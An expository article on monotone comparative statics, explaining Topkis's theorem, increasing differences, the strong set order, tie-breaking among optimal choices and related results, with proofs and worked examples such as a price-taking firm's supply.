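# When the smallest optimal choice rises with a parameter: increasing differences, monotone best responses and optimal thresholds

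## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Monotone comparative statics is the part of economic theory and decision theory that studies the direction in which optimal choices move when circumstances change. It is a branch of comparative statics, which compares a model's solutions at different values of some background quantity and which Strulovici and Weber (2010) trace back to Hicks in 1939 and Samuelson in 1941. The monotone version mostly deals with whether a choice can ever move the wrong way, rather than how far it moves. For example, it can be used to study whether a firm might do best to produce less after the price of its product rises.

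The best-known result in the field is Topkis's theorem. If the payoffs satisfy one condition, called increasing differences, the best choice never falls as the background quantity rises. The payoffs need not be smooth or have a single peak. There may be several best choices, as long as the decision maker breaks ties consistently.

### Choices, parameters and ties

A decision maker picks a number x from a set X of real numbers and receives the payoff f(x,t). The number t is the parameter, something outside the decision maker's control, such as a price or a tax rate. X can be an interval, such as all output levels between 0 and 100, or a list of separate options, such as the number of factories to open. It stays the same at every t. (If the menu itself shrank as t rose, that alone could force the choice down.)

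The maximiser set M(t) contains every x in X that maximises f(x,t) at the parameter value t. A selection is a rule that picks one element of M(t) for each t. The two most important selections are the smallest maximiser, which is the least element of M(t), and the largest maximiser, which is the greatest. Either may fail to exist. For example, if X is the set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1, and f is constant, then every x in X is a maximiser and none is the smallest. Both exist when there are finitely many options.

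A selection is nondecreasing if it never falls as t rises. When each t has a unique maximiser, saying that the optimum goes up means that this maximiser is nondecreasing. With ties, the meaning is less clear. Suppose the best choices are 0 and 2 at a low t, and 1 and 3 at a higher t. The smallest and largest best choices have both gone up, but a selection that picks 2 at the low t and 1 at the higher t has gone down.

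Economists compare sets using the strong set order. A set B is above a set A if, for any a in A and any b in B, the smaller of the two lies in A and the larger lies in B. The lecture slides *Monotone Comparative Statics Finite Data and GARP* (2018) use the pair just described, {0,2} and {1,3}, as an example where this condition fails. If a is 2 and b is 1, the smaller number is 1, which is not in {0,2}, so {1,3} is not above {0,2}.

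The order permits the sets to overlap. A point of A may exceed a point of B, but only if both points belong to both sets. *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on the theory of the firm, explains that the points only in A, the lower set, come first, then the shared points, then the points only in B. For single numbers, the strong set order is the ordinary "at least as large as". For closed intervals, it holds exactly when each endpoint of B is at least as high as the corresponding endpoint of A.

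### Increasing differences

The condition on payoffs concerns the gain from moving up. A function f has increasing differences if, for every x' above x, the gain f(x',t) − f(x,t) is nondecreasing in t. Written out for two parameter values t' above t, this is

f(x',t') − f(x,t') ≥ f(x',t) − f(x,t).

The higher option may be worse than the lower one at both t and t', as long as its disadvantage is no larger at t' than at t.

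*Lecture 4* uses the example of a firm that sells at a market price p. If the firm produces q units at a cost c(q), its profit is pq − c(q). Raising output from q to q' changes profit by p(q' − q) − (c(q') − c(q)). This change increases with p because q' − q is positive and the cost terms don't depend on p. So profit has increasing differences in output and price for any cost function.

Moving two terms across the inequality gives an equivalent condition, that the benefit of a rise in t is at least as large at a high x as at a low one. The condition is therefore symmetric in x and t, and economists call the two complements.

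Increasing differences has a shorter form when payoffs are smooth. Subscripts denote partial derivatives, so f_x is the marginal payoff of x, and f_xx and f_xt are the rates at which it changes with x and t, respectively. If x and t both range over intervals and f_xt exists everywhere, then increasing differences holds exactly when f_xt ≥ 0 everywhere (Sarver 2023, *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*). This is because the gain from x to x' adds up the marginal payoffs in between, and if each of those is nondecreasing in t, so is their sum.

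### What the calculus route requires

Before order-based methods arrived, according to Strulovici and Weber, economists who wanted the direction of change either computed the solution outright or used the implicit function theorem. This theorem describes how the solution of an equation shifts when a parameter in the equation shifts. To apply it here, Sarver makes four assumptions:

- A maximiser exists for every t.
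- f is twice continuously differentiable.
- f_xx is negative, so that f is strictly concave in x and the maximiser is unique.
- The maximiser lies in the interior of X and not at an edge.

Call the unique maximiser x(t). Since it is interior, the marginal payoff there is zero: f_x(x(t),t) = 0. This equation holds at every t, so its left side has a zero derivative with respect to t, and the chain rule gives f_xx · dx/dt + f_xt = 0. Rearranged, that is

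dx/dt = − f_xt / f_xx.

The denominator is negative. So the optimum rises with t, or at least does not fall, exactly when f_xt ≥ 0 at the optimum.

Sarver's example is a monopolist that sells x units at the price P(x) and pays a cost C(x,t). Its profit is P(x)x − C(x,t), so f_xt equals −C_xt, and the direction in which the optimal x moves depends only on whether a higher t lowers marginal cost, not on demand. But assuming that f_xx is negative does restrict demand, because f_xx contains both the slope and the curvature of P. One way to secure concavity is to assume that P is decreasing and concave and that cost is strictly convex. Sarver finds a decreasing P plausible and a concave one much less so. This approach therefore requires a doubtful assumption about demand, even though demand does not affect the direction of the change.

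A positive f_xx would flip the sign of the fraction, but a point where f_x is zero and f_xx is positive is a local minimum, which nobody maximising f would choose. Take f(x,t) = tx − (x² − 1)² with x between −2 and 2, so that f_xt = 1. At t = 0 the payoff has two equally high peaks, at −1 and 1, and a valley at 0. The formula gives dx/dt = 1/8 at each peak and −1/4 at the bottom of the valley, which is never the best choice. As t rises, the best choice increases gradually near −1 while t is negative, jumps to 1 as t passes zero, and then increases gradually again. The formula describes the gradual increases accurately but misses the jump, which is much larger, because its conclusions hold only in a neighbourhood of one optimum.

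The other assumptions are just as irrelevant to the direction. Let f(x,t) = tx with x between 0 and 1. The best choice is 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive, and every x is optimal when t = 0. The choice rises with t even though the optimum is at an endpoint for every t except 0, the maximiser is not unique at t = 0, and f_xx is zero. Uniqueness and an interior solution are needed to write down dx/dt, but not to know which way x moves.

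Differentiability is also unnecessary. Sarver considers a firm that pays a fixed cost F(t) only if it operates, so its costs jump at x = 0. If the fixed cost and the marginal cost both fall as t rises, the firm's profit still has increasing differences. Whether a maximiser exists is a separate question from which way the set of maximisers moves as t rises. When there is no maximiser, that set is empty, and Sarver keeps the two questions separate by counting the empty set as both above and below every other set.

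The formula gives the rate at which the optimal choice changes, such as the 1/8 above, while increasing differences gives only the direction. The formula also needs the sign of f_xt only at the optimum, whereas increasing differences must hold for every pair of choices. Both approaches also depend partly on how payoffs are measured. Applying a strictly increasing function to f leaves every maximiser unchanged, but it can destroy both concavity and increasing differences. For positive x and t, for example, x + t has increasing differences but log(x + t) does not. Weaker conditions, such as single crossing, avoid this problem.

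Conclusions reached under the stronger assumptions often hold without them. Milgrom (1994), in *Comparing Optima*, studied models in which the optimum balances a benefit against a cost, and showed that results derived under many kinds of simplifying assumptions about the benefits remain true for general technologies, convex or not. The assumptions were unnecessary, and they made it harder to see what the results depended on.

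### A table with ties in every row

A small example with no derivatives at all will be useful for what follows. Let X = {0,1,2}, let t take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let the payoffs be these:

| t | f(0,t) | f(1,t) | f(2,t) | Gain from 0 to 1 | Gain from 1 to 2 | M(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | {0,1} |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | {0,1,2} |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | {1,2} |

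Increasing differences holds because the gains never fall down either column. The gain from 0 to 1 is 0, 0 and 1, and the gain from 1 to 2 is −1, 0 and 0. The gain from 0 to 2, the only other pair, is the sum of these two (−1, 0, 1), so it cannot fall either.

The highest payoff in every row is 3, and the last column shows the maximiser set, which contains the options that reach it. These sets rise in the strong set order. Between t = 0 and t = 1 the set gains option 2 at the top, and between t = 1 and t = 2 it loses option 0 at the bottom. The first and last rows don't need a separate comparison, because the strong set order is transitive on nonempty sets. *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) credits this fact to Topkis.

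As t increases, the smallest maximiser is 0, 0, 1 and the largest is 1, 2, 2, so both are nondecreasing. But a decision maker who chooses 1 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1 chooses optimally both times, and the choice falls. Whether optimal choices are nondecreasing can therefore depend on how ties are broken.

### The theorem and where it came from

Topkis's theorem for a single choice variable and a single parameter is that if f has increasing differences and t' > t, then M(t') is above M(t) in the strong set order. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the optimality of one choice at t and of another at t'.

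The result originated outside economics, in a different form. Strulovici and Weber trace the order-based methods to Topkis's 1968 doctoral dissertation. The usual reference is Topkis (1978), *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, published in *Operations Research*. It gave general conditions under which a family of optimisation problems has solutions that rise with the parameter, and allowed the set of feasible choices to vary with the parameter too. Lattices are ordered sets general enough to cover choices with several components.

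The title refers to minimising because the paper treats f as something like a cost. With one choice variable x and one parameter t, a cost function is submodular if the extra cost of a higher x never rises with t. The negative of such a cost function is a payoff with increasing differences, so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the payoff.

Economists took up the theory in the following decade. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) credit this to papers that applied the theory to games, by Vives (1985, 1990) and by Milgrom and Roberts (1990).

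Milgrom and Roberts also had a practical reason, which *Lecture 4* recounts. In the late 1980s they noticed that many American manufacturers were moving to programmable equipment, smaller batches, lower inventories and broader product lines. These firms were making most of the changes together, and very few firms had adopted only a handful. Milgrom and Roberts took this as a sign that the changes were complements, each more worthwhile for a firm that had already made the others. Such changes come in jumps, so Milgrom and Roberts needed mathematics that does not rely on small adjustments and derivatives.

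Increasing differences is sufficient for the maximiser set to rise with the parameter, but not necessary. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a condition that is necessary and sufficient for the solution set to be monotone in the parameters. Amir and Rietzke showed in 2025 that even this condition can be relaxed when the aim is only to compare two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy, and not to follow the optimum through every parameter value in between.

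## The proof by comparing optimality at two parameter values

The version of the theorem about the smallest maximiser is the easiest to prove. Let a be the smallest maximiser at a parameter value t, and let b be any maximiser at a higher value t'. We claim that b is at least as large as a. Suppose instead that b is smaller than a.

1. The option b belongs to X, so the decision maker could have chosen it at t. But a is the smallest member of M(t), and b is smaller still, so b is not in M(t). An available option outside M(t) is strictly worse at t than an option inside it. So f(a,t) − f(b,t) > 0.
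2. Since a is above b, increasing differences applies to the gain from b to a. The gain is at least as large at t' as at t, so f(a,t') − f(b,t') ≥ f(a,t) − f(b,t) > 0.
3. This makes a strictly better than b at t'. Since a also belongs to X, the decision maker could choose it at t', and b is not a maximiser there. That contradicts the choice of b.

The inequality in the first step is strict only because a is the smallest maximiser at t. If a were just some maximiser at t, b might tie with it, and the first step would give only f(a,t) − f(b,t) ≥ 0. Increasing differences preserves the strict inequality when t rises to t', but it could not have made a weak inequality strict. The optimality of b is used only in the last step. The proof also needs a fixed menu, because b has to be available at t and a has to be available at t'.

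Since b was an arbitrary maximiser at t', the argument proves that the smallest maximiser at t lies at or below every maximiser at t', not only the smallest one. If a firm's profit has increasing differences in output and price, and its smallest optimal output is 50 at a price of 10, then every optimal output at a price of 11 is at least 50. This holds however the firm breaks ties at the higher price, and even if no smallest optimal output exists there.

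### The largest maximiser, and menus that move

For the largest maximiser, the proof runs in the opposite direction, from the higher parameter value to the lower. Let b be the largest maximiser at t' and a any maximiser at t, and suppose again that b is below a. Then a is not in M(t'), because it exceeds the largest maximiser there, so the gain from moving from b to a is strictly negative at t'. By increasing differences, the gain is no larger at t, so it is negative there too, which contradicts the optimality of a at t. The largest maximiser at t' is therefore at least as large as every maximiser at t.

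In *Supermodularity and complementarity in economics*, Amir also allows the menu to change with the parameter. The menu is always an interval, and neither end falls as the parameter rises. Suppose a is optimal at t, b is optimal at t', and b is below a. All the proof needs from the menu is that b be available at t and a at t'. Since b is on the menu at t', it is no lower than the bottom of that menu, which is no lower than the bottom of the menu at t. It is also below a, which is on the menu at t, so b is available at t. Similar reasoning shows that a is available at t'.

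Amir and Rietzke use a more general condition, that the menu at t' is above the menu at t in the strong set order. When choices are single numbers, this implies that if b is below a, then b is on the menu at t and a is on the menu at t', which is exactly what the proof needs.

*Timing Games* (2026) has a moving menu of this sort, in which the choice y cannot be below the parameter x. Let y₁ be the optimal choice at x₁ and y₂ the optimal choice at a higher x₂. If y₁ is below x₂, then it is below y₂ whatever the payoffs are, because y₂ is at least x₂. The two-point argument is needed only when y₁ is at least x₂, and then both choices are available at both parameter values.

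### Choices can fall only between double ties

A more direct proof does without a tie-breaking rule. Let a be any maximiser at t and b any maximiser at t', and suppose that b is below a. Then

0 ≤ f(a,t) − f(b,t) ≤ f(a,t') − f(b,t') ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because a is optimal at t, the second follows from increasing differences, and the third holds because b is optimal at t'. The chain begins and ends at zero, so every term in it is zero. Therefore a and b are equally good at each parameter value, and both are optimal at t and at t'. Sarver and *Lecture 4* both prove the theorem this way.

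It follows that M(t') is above M(t) in the strong set order. For any a in M(t) and b in M(t'), the definition requires the smaller of the two to be in M(t) and the larger to be in M(t'). If b is at least a, this holds because a is in M(t) and b is in M(t'). If b is below a, the two are in a double tie, so b is also in M(t) and a is also in M(t').

So if a decision maker's choice falls as t rises, the old and new choices must be tied at both values of t. In the earlier table with ties in every row, the choice falls from 1 to 0, and both options are worth 3 at t = 0 and at t = 1. Staying at 1 would have been just as good.

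The tie must also last the whole way from t to t'. Let s be a parameter value between them. The gain from b to a is nondecreasing and is zero at both t and t', so it is zero at s. No third option c can beat them there:

- If c is above b, the gain from b to c is at most zero at t', because b is optimal there. It can be no larger at s.
- If c is below b, the gain from c to b is at least zero at t, because b is optimal there too. It can be no smaller at s.

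Hence a and b are both optimal at s. So if even one parameter value from t to t' has a unique maximiser, the optimal choice cannot fall between t and t'. In the earlier example f(x,t) = tx, ties occur only at t = 0, so no selection can fall.

### A price-taking firm with any cost function

The firm in the earlier example sells at a market price p and chooses its output q to maximise pq − c(q). Its profit has increasing differences in output and price for any cost function c, so the theorem implies that its smallest and largest optimal outputs, where they exist, are nondecreasing in the price. This holds even if the cost function includes a fixed cost, jumps at certain outputs or has stretches where each extra unit costs less than the last.

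Suppose, for example, that a firm can make up to three units, at these costs:

| Output q | Cost c(q) | Profit at p = 2 | Profit at p = 3 | Profit at p = 4 | Profit at p = 6 | Profit at p = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The first unit costs 5, the second 1 and the third 6, so the cost function isn't convex. The firm produces nothing at prices below 3, two units at prices between 3 and 6, and three units at prices above 6. It is indifferent between 0 and 2 units at a price of 3, and between 2 and 3 units at a price of 6. No price makes a single unit the best choice, but output never falls as the price rises.

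The calculus approach needs more care here. *Lecture 4* considers a smooth cost function whose marginal cost falls and then rises. Once the price exceeds the lowest average cost, the price equals marginal cost at two outputs. The higher output is optimal, while the lower one is a local minimum of profit and decreases as the price rises, like the valley in the earlier two-peaked example.

A firm may also be able to produce the same output with many combinations of inputs. Wolitzky handles this in *Lectures 6–7* by letting c(q) be the least the firm can spend on inputs to produce q. The result holds for any c, so it needs no assumptions about the production function.

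For this firm, ties can't produce a fall either. Let q be optimal at the price p, and q' at a higher price p'. The two optimality conditions are

pq − c(q) ≥ pq' − c(q')

p'q' − c(q') ≥ p'q − c(q).

Add them, and the costs cancel. What remains is

(p' − p)(q' − q) ≥ 0.

Since p' is above p, q' is at least q, whichever optimal outputs the firm picks at the two prices. The firm can't be indifferent between the same two outputs at both prices, because the gain from producing more strictly rises with the price (strictly increasing differences) and so can't be zero at both.

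### Revealed preference and the law of supply

Economists call the last inequality the law of supply. It also holds for a firm with many inputs and outputs. Let y be a production plan that lists the quantity of each good, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, and let p list the prices. Profit is then p·y, the sum of each price times its quantity. If the firm chooses y at prices p and y' at prices p', from the same set of feasible plans, adding the two optimality conditions gives

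(p' − p)·(y' − y) ≥ 0.

When only one price rises, every other term in the sum is zero. So the firm supplies no less of that good if it is an output, and uses no more of it if it is an input. As *Lecture 4* points out, the law does not determine how the other quantities respond. If steel becomes more expensive, the firm won't use more of it, but it might use more or less aluminium.

This is a revealed-preference argument. We can infer what the firm finds profitable from what it chose when other options were available, without knowing its costs. Suppose a firm made 10 units when the price was 4 and 8 units when the price was 5. If it was maximising profit, the first choice implies that going from 8 units to 10 adds at most 8 to its costs, because the two extra units earned 8. The second implies that it adds at least 10, because the firm gave up 10 in revenue by not making them. No single cost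 function satisfies both conditions, so either the firm's costs changed between the two observations or it wasn't maximising profit.

*Lecture 3*, from the same course as *Lecture 4*, gives the general test, the weak axiom of profit maximisation. At the prices in each observation, the firm's chosen plan must earn at least as much as the plan it chose in any other observation. Observed prices and plans are consistent with profit maximisation exactly when every pair of observations passes this test. Adding the two inequalities for a pair gives the law of supply.

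The same addition works for other payoffs. In general it gives

f(a,t) + f(b,t') ≥ f(b,t) + f(a,t').

Any parts of the payoff that depend only on the choice or only on the parameter appear on both sides and cancel. *Lecture 5*, the next set of notes in the course, applies the theorem to a firm that faces a downward-sloping demand curve and buys a single input at a price w. The firm's profit from using z units of the input is R(z) − wz, where R(z) is revenue. Revenue depends on both the demand curve and the production function, but it cancels, leaving (w' − w)(z' − z) ≤ 0. A rise in the input's price therefore never makes the firm use more of it, even though the firm doesn't take its output price as given. Economists also use this argument for two types of a privately informed player, adding their incentive constraints instead of the two optimality conditions.

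The two payoff functions can belong to different decision makers. Amir and Rietzke compare a monopolist with a planner who maximises the monopolist's profit plus the buyers' surplus, which is what the good is worth to buyers minus what they pay for it. They allow for many goods, but the case of one good needs only the proof above. If demand slopes down, the buyers' surplus never falls as output rises, so any increase in output brings at least as large a gain to the planner as to the monopolist. The proof, with the monopolist's payoff as f(x,t) and the planner's as f(x,t'), then shows that the planner's set of optimal outputs is above the monopolist's for any cost function.

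### Where such proofs go wrong

The proof is short, but it is easy to lose the strict inequality. If a is an arbitrary maximiser at t, then f(a,t) ≥ f(b,t), and increasing differences give only f(a,t') ≥ f(b,t'). This doesn't contradict the optimality of b, because a and b may tie at t'. In *Timing Games*, the proof that the optimal choice is nondecreasing has two weak optimality inequalities at this point, and they imply that equality must hold. Ruling out a fall then requires the tie-breaking rule.

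*Lecture 5* makes a related slip. It correctly observes that the proof depends only on the sign of the gain, so it proposes a weaker condition than increasing differences: if the gain from a lower option to a higher one is at least zero at t, it must be at least zero at t'. This condition doesn't guarantee that M(t') is above M(t). Suppose options 0 and 1 are worth 0 and 1 at t, and both are worth 0 at t'. The gain from 0 to 1 is 1 at t and 0 at t', so the condition holds, but the smallest maximiser falls from 1 to 0. The condition must also require a strictly positive gain at t to stay strictly positive at t', as Wolitzky's definition of single crossing does.

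Another mistake is to break ties at the wrong parameter value. For the smallest maximiser, the proof needs a to be the smallest at t, the lower value. Knowing that b is the smallest at t' doesn't help, since this only rules out maximisers below b, and a is above it. For the largest maximiser, the proof needs b to be the largest at t'. The choice that falls from 1 to 0 in the table breaks both ties the wrong way, taking the largest maximiser at the lower value and the smallest at the higher one.

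Checking increasing differences only near the current optimum is also a mistake. Suppose that options 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0, 2 and 3 at t, and 0, −4 and −2 at t'. The best choice at t is option 2, and its advantage over the neighbouring option 1 rises from 1 at t to 2 at t'. The best choice still falls to option 0 at t', because the advantage of option 2 over option 0 drops from 3 to −2. The proof compares a with b, which may be far from a, and one doesn't know which pair that will be without solving the problem at t'.

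## Ties, and why the smallest maximiser is chosen

Since an optimal choice can fall only between two options in a double tie, the tie-breaking rule decides whether it ever does. The table with ties in every row, where the maximiser sets are {0,1}, {0,1,2} and {1,2}, allows 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 selections, of which eight never fall and four do. Some of the rules that produce them are:

| Tie-breaking rule | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | Does the choice fall? |
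|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Always the largest | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Smallest at t = 0, largest afterwards | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Largest at t = 0, smallest afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Largest at t = 0 and t = 1, smallest at t = 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Option 1 whenever it is optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Switching from the smallest to the largest maximiser as t rises never lowers the choice, because the smallest maximiser at t is at or below every maximiser at a higher t'. Switching from the largest at t to the smallest at t' avoids lowering the choice only if M(t) and M(t') have at most one option in common. If they share two options c < d, the choice is at least d at t and at most c at t', so it falls.

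### Any fixed ranking of the options works

The rule in the last row, which favours option 1, belongs to a large family. If the decision maker ranks all the options once, in any order, and at each t picks the highest-ranked member of M(t), the choice never falls as t rises. The ranking needn't depend on size; alphabetical order by name would do.

To see why, suppose the pick is a at t and a smaller b at a higher t'. Then a and b are in a double tie, so both are maximisers at both t and t'. Picking a at t means that a ranks above b, but picking b at t' means the opposite, which is a contradiction. Always choosing the smallest maximiser is the special case in which lower numbers rank first.

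The choice also never falls as t rises if the decision maker keeps the current option for as long as it is optimal and then moves to any maximiser. If a is optimal at t but not at a higher t', every maximiser at t' lies above a, because a lower one would tie with a at both parameter values and a would still be optimal. Kukushkin (2010), in *Strategic complementarity and substitutability without transitive indifference*, uses this idea in reverse for a finite list of parameter values, starting at the highest and keeping each choice on the way down until it stops being acceptable. The drawback of this inertia is that the choice depends on history. At t = 1 in the table, the decision maker may be holding option 0 after arriving from below but option 2 after arriving from above.

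Many tie-breaking rules work, but economists nearly always use the smallest or the largest maximiser, partly because all the other optimal choices lie between them. An economist who doesn't know how a firm breaks ties can still give a range for its output, and neither end of that range falls as the price rises. The result for the smallest maximiser also holds under a weaker condition than increasing differences, since its proof uses only the fact that a strict gain at t remains strict at t'.

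Choosing the smallest maximiser also makes economic sense if each unit of x carries a tiny cost δ that the model leaves out. Subtracting δx from the payoff preserves increasing differences, because δx doesn't depend on t. With finitely many options and a small enough δ, the smallest original maximiser becomes the only maximiser. In the table, δ = 0.01 gives the unique best choices 0, 0 and 1.

### Breaking ties at random

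Suppose the decision maker draws uniformly at random from M(t), independently at each t. In the table, the probability of choosing at least 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 1, and the probability of choosing 2 rises from 0 to 1/3 to 1/2. The average choice rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5. But four of the twelve equally likely selections fall somewhere, so the decision maker has a 1/3 probability of lowering their choice at some point as t rises.

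The rise in distribution holds whenever the maximiser sets are finite. Imagine that the decision maker instead shuffles the options once, like a deck of cards, and at every t picks the member of M(t) nearest the top. Each member is equally likely to be nearest the top, so at any single t the probabilities are the same as with fresh draws. But a shuffled deck is a fixed ranking, so this choice never falls, and the probability that it reaches any given level can't fall either. (If the menu is infinite, it is enough to shuffle the members of M(t) and M(t') for the two values under comparison.)

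Average choices in such a population would therefore match the prediction, but data on individuals would show many apparent violations, each of them a move between options that the person valued equally.

### Strictly increasing differences

Strictly increasing differences rule out double ties for any payoff, as they did for the price-taking firm, so no selection can fall as t rises. *Lecture 5* calls this the monotone selection theorem. Every maximiser at t' is then at least as large as every maximiser at t, so M(t) and M(t') share at most one option. Amir and Rietzke describe such an M(t) as "completely lower" than M(t'), a stronger relation than the strong set order. Sarver derives the same conclusion from the weaker condition that if a higher option is at least as good as a lower one at t, it must be strictly better at t'.

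Shannon's *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995) gives separate necessary and sufficient conditions for the maximisers to rise in a weak sense and in a strong sense. The weak sense ensures that some increasing selection exists, and the strong sense rules out a decreasing selection.

Strictness also means that, when t ranges over the real numbers, ties occur at no more than countably many values of t. For each t with a tie, take the open interval between two of the maximisers. Intervals for different values of t can't overlap, because every maximiser at the lower t is at or below every maximiser at the higher one. Each interval therefore contains a rational number that no other interval contains, and there are only countably many rational numbers.

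With n options and strictly increasing differences, there are at most n − 1 values of t at which options tie for the best. The firm that could make up to three units has four possible outputs, counting zero, so it can be indifferent at no more than three prices. It is indifferent at only two prices, 3 and 6. If the price is drawn from a continuous probability distribution, the chance that it equals either of these is zero, so the tie-breaking rule hardly matters. If differences are only weakly increasing, ties can last over whole ranges of t. For example, if the payoff doesn't depend on x, all options tie at every t.

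### When the choice strictly rises

Strictly increasing differences do not make the choice strictly increasing. *Lecture 5* gives an example in which x can be any real number and t is 1 or 2:

f(x,t) = tx if x ≤ 0, and f(x,t) = (t − 3)x if x > 0.

Each extra unit of x adds t to the payoff when x is below zero and t − 3 when x is above zero. Raising t from 1 to 2 increases both amounts by 1, so the gain from moving to any higher x strictly rises. But the best choice is x = 0 at both values of t, because the payoff has a kink there. Its slope changes from 1 to −2 at t = 1, and from 2 to −1 at t = 2. A positive x would be as good as zero only once t reached 3.

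Gaps in the menu can have the same effect. For example, the firm that makes whole units produces two at every price between 3 and 6. The edge of the menu can also have this effect. In the earlier example f(x,t) = tx, the best choice stays at 1 for every positive t.

Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, give sufficient conditions for a strict rise, both with and without binding constraints. They strengthen single crossing to a condition on derivatives and then argue from first-order conditions. With one choice variable, the argument needs three assumptions:

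- X is an interval and f is differentiable in x.
- The marginal payoff f_x is strictly increasing in t at every x.
- Some maximiser a at t lies in the interior of X.

Since a is an interior maximiser, f_x(a,t) = 0. At a higher t' the marginal payoff at a is positive, so a slightly higher choice is better and a is no longer optimal. The second assumption also implies strictly increasing differences, so no maximiser at t' is below a. Every maximiser at t' is therefore strictly above a. This argument does not require concavity, and the maximiser may jump.

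Without the second assumption, smoothness and strictly increasing differences don't guarantee that the best choice strictly rises with t. Let f(x,t) = tx³ − x², with x from −1 to 1 and t strictly between −1 and 1. The gain from moving from x to a larger x' includes the term t(x'³ − x³), so it strictly rises with t. But the payoff equals −x²(1 − tx), and 1 − tx is always positive, so x = 0 is the unique best choice at every t. The marginal payoff at x = 0 is zero for every t.

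Economists don't all mean the same thing by "strictly increasing differences", which can hide this problem. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) cite Edlin and Shannon for the statement that strictly increasing differences suffice for a strictly higher optimal price. They take the term to mean that the cross-derivative is positive at every point. This definition excludes tx³ − x², whose cross-derivative, 3x², is zero at x = 0.

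In their problem, a seller with unit cost c charges p and sells D(p − Δ) units, so buyers will pay more when Δ rises. The cross-derivative of the profit (p − c)D(p − Δ) is −D''(p − Δ)·(p − c) − D'(p − Δ), which is positive if p is at least c and demand is concave and slopes down. For example, if c = 2 and D(p − Δ) = 10 − (p − Δ), the best price is 6 + Δ/2, which strictly rises with Δ.

### When a smallest maximiser exists

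With finitely many options, there is always a smallest maximiser. With infinitely many, the usual sufficient conditions are that X is compact (closed and bounded, for a set of numbers) and that f is upper semicontinuous in x. Upper semicontinuity allows the payoff to jump, but the payoff at the jump must be at least as high as any level that nearby payoffs approach.

A fixed cost that a firm avoids by shutting down satisfies this condition, because profit at zero output is higher than the profit the firm approaches as output shrinks towards zero. A bonus for producing strictly more than 10 units violates it. If output is costly and the bonus is large, the firm wants to exceed 10 by as little as possible, but there is no smallest output above 10, so no choice is optimal. A bonus for producing at least 10 units satisfies the condition, because the firm receives it at exactly 10.

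The proof that the two conditions suffice starts with a sequence of options whose payoffs approach the supremum. Because X is compact, a subsequence converges to a member of X, and upper semicontinuity ensures that the payoff there equals the supremum. So M(t) isn't empty. By the same reasoning, the limit of any convergent sequence of maximisers is also a maximiser, so M(t) is closed. It is also bounded, because X is, and a nonempty, closed and bounded set of numbers has a smallest and a largest member.

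Che, Kim and Kojima's *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019) states a version of upper semicontinuity that uses only the order of the options, so it also covers options that aren't numbers. Along any chain of options that rises or falls to a limit, the payoffs must not converge to a value above the payoff at the limit. For a compact set of numbers, this is the same as ordinary upper semicontinuity.

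Compactness of X alone does not guarantee a smallest maximiser. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, and let the payoff be 1 at every positive x and 0 at x = 0. Every positive x is optimal, and none is the smallest. One could instead use the infimum of M(t), the greatest number that is no larger than any maximiser. The infimum is still nondecreasing in t. If it fell as the parameter rose from t to t', some maximiser b at t' would lie below every maximiser at t. But b would then tie with each of them at both t and t', so b would also be a maximiser at t, which is a contradiction. However, the infimum may not itself be optimal. In this example it is 0, which has the lowest payoff.

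### Nondecreasing selections without a least element

Kukushkin (2009) proved in *On the existence of monotone selections* that a nondecreasing selection exists whenever the maximiser sets are nonempty and rise in the strong set order, even if those sets are not closed or have no least element. The theorem also covers parameters that are only partially ordered, and choices with finitely many components if the possible choices form a lattice.

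When choices are single numbers, the argument about fixed rankings gives a quick proof that a nondecreasing selection exists. It requires a ranking in which every M(t) has a top member, and ranking by size may not provide one. But by Zermelo's theorem, which relies on the axiom of choice, every set has an ordering in which each nonempty subset has a first member. Picking the first member of each M(t) in that ordering gives a nondecreasing selection. However, the theorem doesn't supply a usable ordering of the real numbers, so the proof shows that a selection exists without giving a rule anyone could follow.

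Any optimal choice can be part of such a selection, because the decision maker can rank it first. Kukushkin's 2010 paper proves a more general result like this for preferences that needn't come from a payoff function.

The 2009 paper also considers sets that rise in a weaker sense. Suppose a is in the set at t, b is in the set at a larger t', and b is below a. The weaker order requires a to be in the later set or b to be in the earlier one, but it doesn't require both. A nondecreasing selection may then fail to exist. In Kukushkin's example, t runs from −1 to 1. The set is {t/2} when t isn't zero, and at t = 0 it contains every number from −1 to 1 except 0. A nondecreasing selection's value at t = 0 would have to be at least t/2 for every negative t and at most t/2 for every positive t, so it would have to be 0, which isn't in the set.

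Kukushkin rules this out by assuming that each set has a minimal element and that every chain of options in it has a least upper bound within the set. With the resulting theorem, Kukushkin correctly proved an existence result from the appendix to Shannon and Milgrom's 1994 paper. The appendix had derived the result from a misquoted version of a theorem by Veinott, and that version is false.

### What happens at a jump

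Suppose X is compact, t ranges over an interval, and f is jointly continuous in x and t. The smallest maximiser is then left-continuous in t, which means that as t rises towards a value s, it approaches its value at s. It may jump immediately after s.

To prove this, let L be the limit of the smallest maximiser as t rises to s. The limit exists because the smallest maximiser never falls as t rises and X is bounded. For the same reason, L can't exceed the smallest maximiser at s. At every t below s, the smallest maximiser is at least as good as any option x, so by continuity L is at least as good as x at s. L is therefore optimal at s, so it can't be below the smallest maximiser there, and the two are equal. A symmetric argument, with t falling to s, shows that the largest maximiser is right-continuous.

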